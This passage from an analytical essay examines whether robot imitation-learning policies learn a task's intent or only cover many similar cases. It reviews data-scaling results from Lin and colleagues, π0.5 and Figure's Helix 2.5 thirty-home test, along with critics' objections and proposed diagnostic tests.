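P(survives) = (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the rules "put it on the largest flat surface" and "put it in the tray" give different results in 10% of kitchens. If the demonstrator follows the tray rule, there is about a 3% chance that demonstrations in 32 kitchens will all fit the surface rule too. More demonstrations in the same arrangement of the same kitchen do not lower that chance.

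A reading that differs from the intended one in 1% of kitchens has a 72% chance of surviving 32 kitchens, but it would cause a failure in only 1% of new ones. If a reading differs in a fraction p of kitchens, the chance that it survives k kitchens and then fails in the next is p(1 − p)ᵏ. This is at most 1.1% with 32 kitchens and 0.6% with 64. An ideal learner can therefore do well without working out exactly what the demonstrator wanted, although many such readings together could still add up to a noticeable risk.

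The calculation assumes that the new kitchens resemble the training kitchens and that the learner drops an interpretation of the demonstrations as soon as the data contradict it. Real networks can take longer to do this. The maze agent, for example, kept heading for the corner after the cheese's position began to vary.

### Thirty-two places, fifty demonstrations each

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how much variety a real robot needs in its training data. They used behavioural cloning to train a separate policy for each task, from demonstrations that people recorded with a hand-held gripper. In one task, the robot pours water from a bottle into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In another, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forwards.

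They recorded each task in 32 environments, with a different object in each, and trained policies on random subsets of this data. The tests took place in eight new environments with new objects. Testers gave points for each step, and the maximum total score S was 1. The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − S = β Mᵅ

M is the number of environment-object pairs, and β and α are constants fitted to the results, with α negative. More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping, and performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair (400, 800 and 1,600 in total for 8, 16 and 32 pairs).

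With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations for each, the policies succeeded 85% of the time at pouring water and 92.5% at placing the mouse. The same method achieved 87.5% for folding towels and 90% for unplugging a charger. Four people recorded the data for these last two tasks in one afternoon. But success varied considerably between places, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the eight test environments for pouring water.

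These results are limited evidence about changes in layout. Lin and colleagues describe the differences between environments mainly as lighting, background and irrelevant objects. The pouring task places the bottle at random on the table, so the policy had probably seen it in many positions during training. The study shows that cloning can handle moved objects if their positions also varied in training, but not how far objects can be from those positions before the policy fails.

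Varied demonstrations alone were also not enough. The policies used a large image network already trained on other images. When Lin and colleagues started this network from random weights instead, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Demonstrations from thirty-two places may be enough for a policy to learn which visual features matter, but apparently not for it to learn those features from scratch.

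### From 3 homes to 104

In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence tested the same idea on longer household tasks. The company's π0.5 model, discussed earlier, controlled two-armed robots on wheels that had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed.

The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They used the same number of distinct training examples for every version, so the comparison separates the effect of variety from that of the amount of data. They then tested the versions in mock homes that were not in any of the training data. Average performance generally improved with the number of locations.

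For comparison, they trained another version on data from the test homes. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well, so being in unfamiliar homes did little to reduce its performance. This is strong evidence for varied data because the comparison separates the difficulty of a new home from the difficulty of the chore.

But robot data from 104 locations was not enough to achieve this. π0.5 was also trained on data from other robots, web images and text, and descriptions of the steps in each task. Without this additional data, a model trained on the 104 locations did much worse, and so did one trained on the test homes. In π0.5's first training phase, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks.

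Different sources helped with different problems. Removing the data from other robots made the model worse at the chores. Removing the web data made no significant difference to how well it did the chores, but made it much worse at picking up unfamiliar kinds of objects when given their names.

Even a model with this background can fail in a new home. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues looked for tasks that π0.5 could not carry over to an unseen home after training on robot data from multiple homes. In the new home, it succeeded 32% of the time at tidying a spice rack and 25% of the time at tidying the top of a dresser. When the researchers added three hours of recordings per task of people tidying in that same home, success rose to 71% and 50%. The low scores are not typical, because the tasks were chosen for the model's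 poor performance on them. The improved scores are no longer zero-shot, because the added recordings came from the test home.

### Thirty rented homes

The largest test of this kind comes from Figure, a humanoid robot company. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for its robots to work in "without any new training". Figure published its own account, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*, with the announcement.

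Figure first trained the Helix 2.5 model on Index, its collection of recordings of human behaviour. It then fine-tuned a separate policy for each of three chores, using data from other places. The homes, toys, towels and bedding in the test were new to the policies, but the chores were not. Each policy stayed the same in all 30 homes.

A run counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore. It had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or arrange two pillows and spread a duvet over a bed. If a person had to step in for safety, the run counted as a failure. The Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), gives the counts from Figure's chart:

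| Chore | Without Index training | With Index training |
|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. Both versions had the same architecture, the same training on the chores and the same test conditions, so the gain comes from the earlier training on Index.

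The comparison does not show that this gain required recordings of human behaviour. The version without Index started from random weights, and Lin and colleagues found that a policy with an untrained image network can fail almost completely even with varied demonstrations. A baseline that started from an existing vision-language model, as Figure's earlier Helix 02 did, would be more informative.

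Counting only complete chores also makes the difference look larger. If each toy were an independent and equally difficult step, succeeding with all 14 or so toys in 40% of runs would correspond to a success rate of about 94% per toy, and the other version's 5% to about 81%. For towels, the same calculation gives 89% and 54%. These are still large gains, but by this estimate the weaker version also succeeded at more than half of the individual steps.

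The Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 (Tencent Tech), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, reports that none of the test chores made up more than 1.90% of Index, a collection that grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, a chore with a 1.90% share would gain about 960 hours of recordings a day, so the robot may still have learned from a great many examples of people folding towels.

Figure also trained on one, two, four and eight times a base amount of Index data. Each doubling made the model better at predicting the robot's next action, and the smaller runs accurately predicted the error of the largest. But these results measure prediction error rather than finished chores, and Lin and colleagues found that prediction error on held-out demonstrations often did not match real-world performance. We therefore can't tell from them how much more data it would take to raise 56% to, say,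 95%.

### Objections from other roboticists

Figure ran the test itself, although *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿 [ifanr], 2026) reports that the evaluation was blind. Two other roboticists criticised the results within days, according to the technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark) in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

Tony Zhao, who helped create the ACT policy and now runs a competitor, Sunday Robotics, objected that Figure's robot failed almost half the time. He argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Sunday Robotics reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes, but each attempt involved a single garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all away.

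Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon and now develops humanoid robots, considers the results proof that imitation learning does not generalise. He argues that a system that generalises should work in a new place every time.

Zhao's objection is fair for anyone who wants to buy such a robot. Ensslen's conclusion does not follow, because his definition combines unreliability with failure to generalise. A robot that succeeds 56% of the time in both its training homes and new ones is unreliable, but it performs no worse in the new homes. To measure generalisation, Figure would have to report how the same policies perform in their training homes.

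There is indirect evidence that Helix 2.5 lost fairly little performance when it moved to a new site. Tencent Tech reports that it matched a Helix 02 policy that had trained on data from its own test site, and needed only half as much data on the chore. But the two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison for π0.5.

### Learned intent or enough cases

Success in new homes doesn't show whether a policy has learned the purpose of the chore. The policy might represent the goal "all toys in the basket" and work towards it, or it might have learned thousands of local responses, such as reaching for a toy on the floor and letting go above a basket. Both kinds of policy would behave much the same in an ordinary living room.

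The Helix test could not easily distinguish them. Each policy had only one chore, with the same purpose in training and in the test, so it never had to infer which purpose applied. GeekPark describes the robot stepping back from a bad position and walking around the bed to continue. The robot was doing more than replaying a fixed movement, but a policy could also learn such corrections from examples.

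π0.5's behaviour on LIBERO suggests that varied training does not produce a stable goal. After fine-tuning on tasks with almost fixed positions, the model that can tidy unfamiliar homes usually reached for an object's old place, even though it could still locate the object internally.

Varying the scenes cannot teach a policy a rule that the demonstrations don't show. Kareer and colleagues trained a policy on data in which a robot packed eggs into cartons without sorting them. The policy could handle the eggs but distributed them between two cartons at random, which gave 57% sorting accuracy. After the researchers added recordings of people sorting eggs by colour, accuracy rose to 78%. Demonstrations of unsorted packing in more kitchens could not have taught the policy to sort this way, because none of them would have shown that colour mattered.

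The researchers had also labelled each step of these recordings in words. The policy learned to predict both the labels and the movements, so it may have learned the rule partly as a series of short-term goals. Either way, the training data had to contain the rule, and variety in everything else only helps the policy follow it in more places.

### Tests that could tell them apart

The most useful tests would use situations in which knowing the goal and having seen many similar cases lead to different behaviour. Suppose a policy has trained on thousands of tables with trays in different places, but never on any of these situations:

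| Test | If the policy pursues the goal | If it depends on similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tray in a region left out of training | Succeeds about as often as elsewhere | Succeeds less often the further the tray is from any training position |
| Block already in the tray | Leaves it there | May push it anyway |
| Tray full, empty box beside it | Puts the block in the box | Pushes the block against the full tray |

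The policy could also fail the first test because the omitted region is hard for the arm to reach. To check this, the researchers would need a second policy whose training includes that region. If the second policy succeeds there and the first does not, the missing data caused the failure. They should also record which object the robot approaches, because a robot that heads for the right box but drops the block has a different problem from one that ignores the box.

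The last test is the most demanding because the robot has to infer why the block was going into the tray. The hardest level of The Imitator Game, which uses substitute objects, comes close to this test, but the models had already trained on robot demonstrations with those objects.

Passing all three tests would show that the policy behaves as if it had a written goal, even in cases outside its training, which is what a user needs. It would not prove that the network contains anything resembling such a goal. The large household tests currently measure mostly success in new homes of a familiar kind, where the two explanations predict the same result.

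### The price of variety

Varied data for a single short task can be collected quickly. In one afternoon, four people collected enough for Lin and colleagues to train two policies that succeeded about 90% of the time. Higher reliability would take far more data. They estimate that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would require 1,191 environment-object pairs, about 37 times as many as the 32 that gave a score of 0.93. At 50 demonstrations per pair, that is almost 60,000 demonstrations, or about 19 such afternoons for one task, not counting the time needed to find 1,191 places to record in. The estimate extends the fitted curve far beyond the data.

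Longer tasks are harder to cover because each step can vary independently. Black and colleagues think that recording more robot data can't feasibly cover the plausible situations in a task such as cleaning a kitchen, so they added data from other sources.

Figure is trying to expand coverage with recordings of people, which can be made without a robot. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership to help build its dataset with Brookfield, a company that owns more than 100,000 homes. Figure has also committed 3.5 billion dollars to computing power, according to GeekPark. This spending could be reasonable if one model learns thousands of chores from the same data, but it is far more than most research groups can afford.

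Rare situations are hard to cover even with a large dataset. If a full tray with an empty box beside it occurs in one home in 500, a dataset from 104 homes has a 19% chance of containing at least one example. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,500 homes, and one example might not teach the policy much. A planner with a rule about full containers can handle the situation without any examples, but that rule has to be written or learned, and the robot's vision system has to recognise that the tray is full.

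When a tray has simply been moved, a separate goal representation may add little if the training data already contain movements for many tray positions. The robot needs to learn those movements anyway, even if it always knows where the tray is. Representing intent explicitly is more likely to be worthwhile when the right action depends on a purpose that rarely leads to that action in the data.

### Goals as part of the training data

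Varied data and explicit goals can also work together, and π0.5 already combines them. Given a command such as "clean the bedroom", it first writes a subtask such as "pick up the pillow" and then chooses its movements:

π(a, g | o, c) = π(a | o, g) × π(g | o, c)

Here c is the command, g is the subtask, o is what the robot observes, and a is the next series of movements. The command affects the movements only through the subtask, so the subtask is an explicit short-term goal. People wrote the subtask labels for the training data, and the model learned to predict them in new scenes.

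Black and colleagues tested how much these labels contribute. The full model did best. A version that was trained on the labels but went straight from command to movement came second, and a version trained without them did significantly worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning to describe the steps, even when the robot did not describe them while working.

A small amount of information about goals helped a lot. People guided the robot through chores by choosing each subtask in turn, while the robot controlled its own movements. These sessions supplied only about 11% of the subtask examples from mobile robots, but the model did significantly worse without them. The full model even did slightly better than a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks during the test.

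Programs can also benefit from variety, provided that they express relations between objects instead of fixed distances. RAPID's programs, for example, benefited from practice in varied simulated scenes.

π0.5's subtasks contain less of the demonstrator's purpose than a full goal does. "Put the block in the tray" is enough when the tray has moved. When the tray is full, the model has to predict a different subtask, and its training data must have taught it when to do so.
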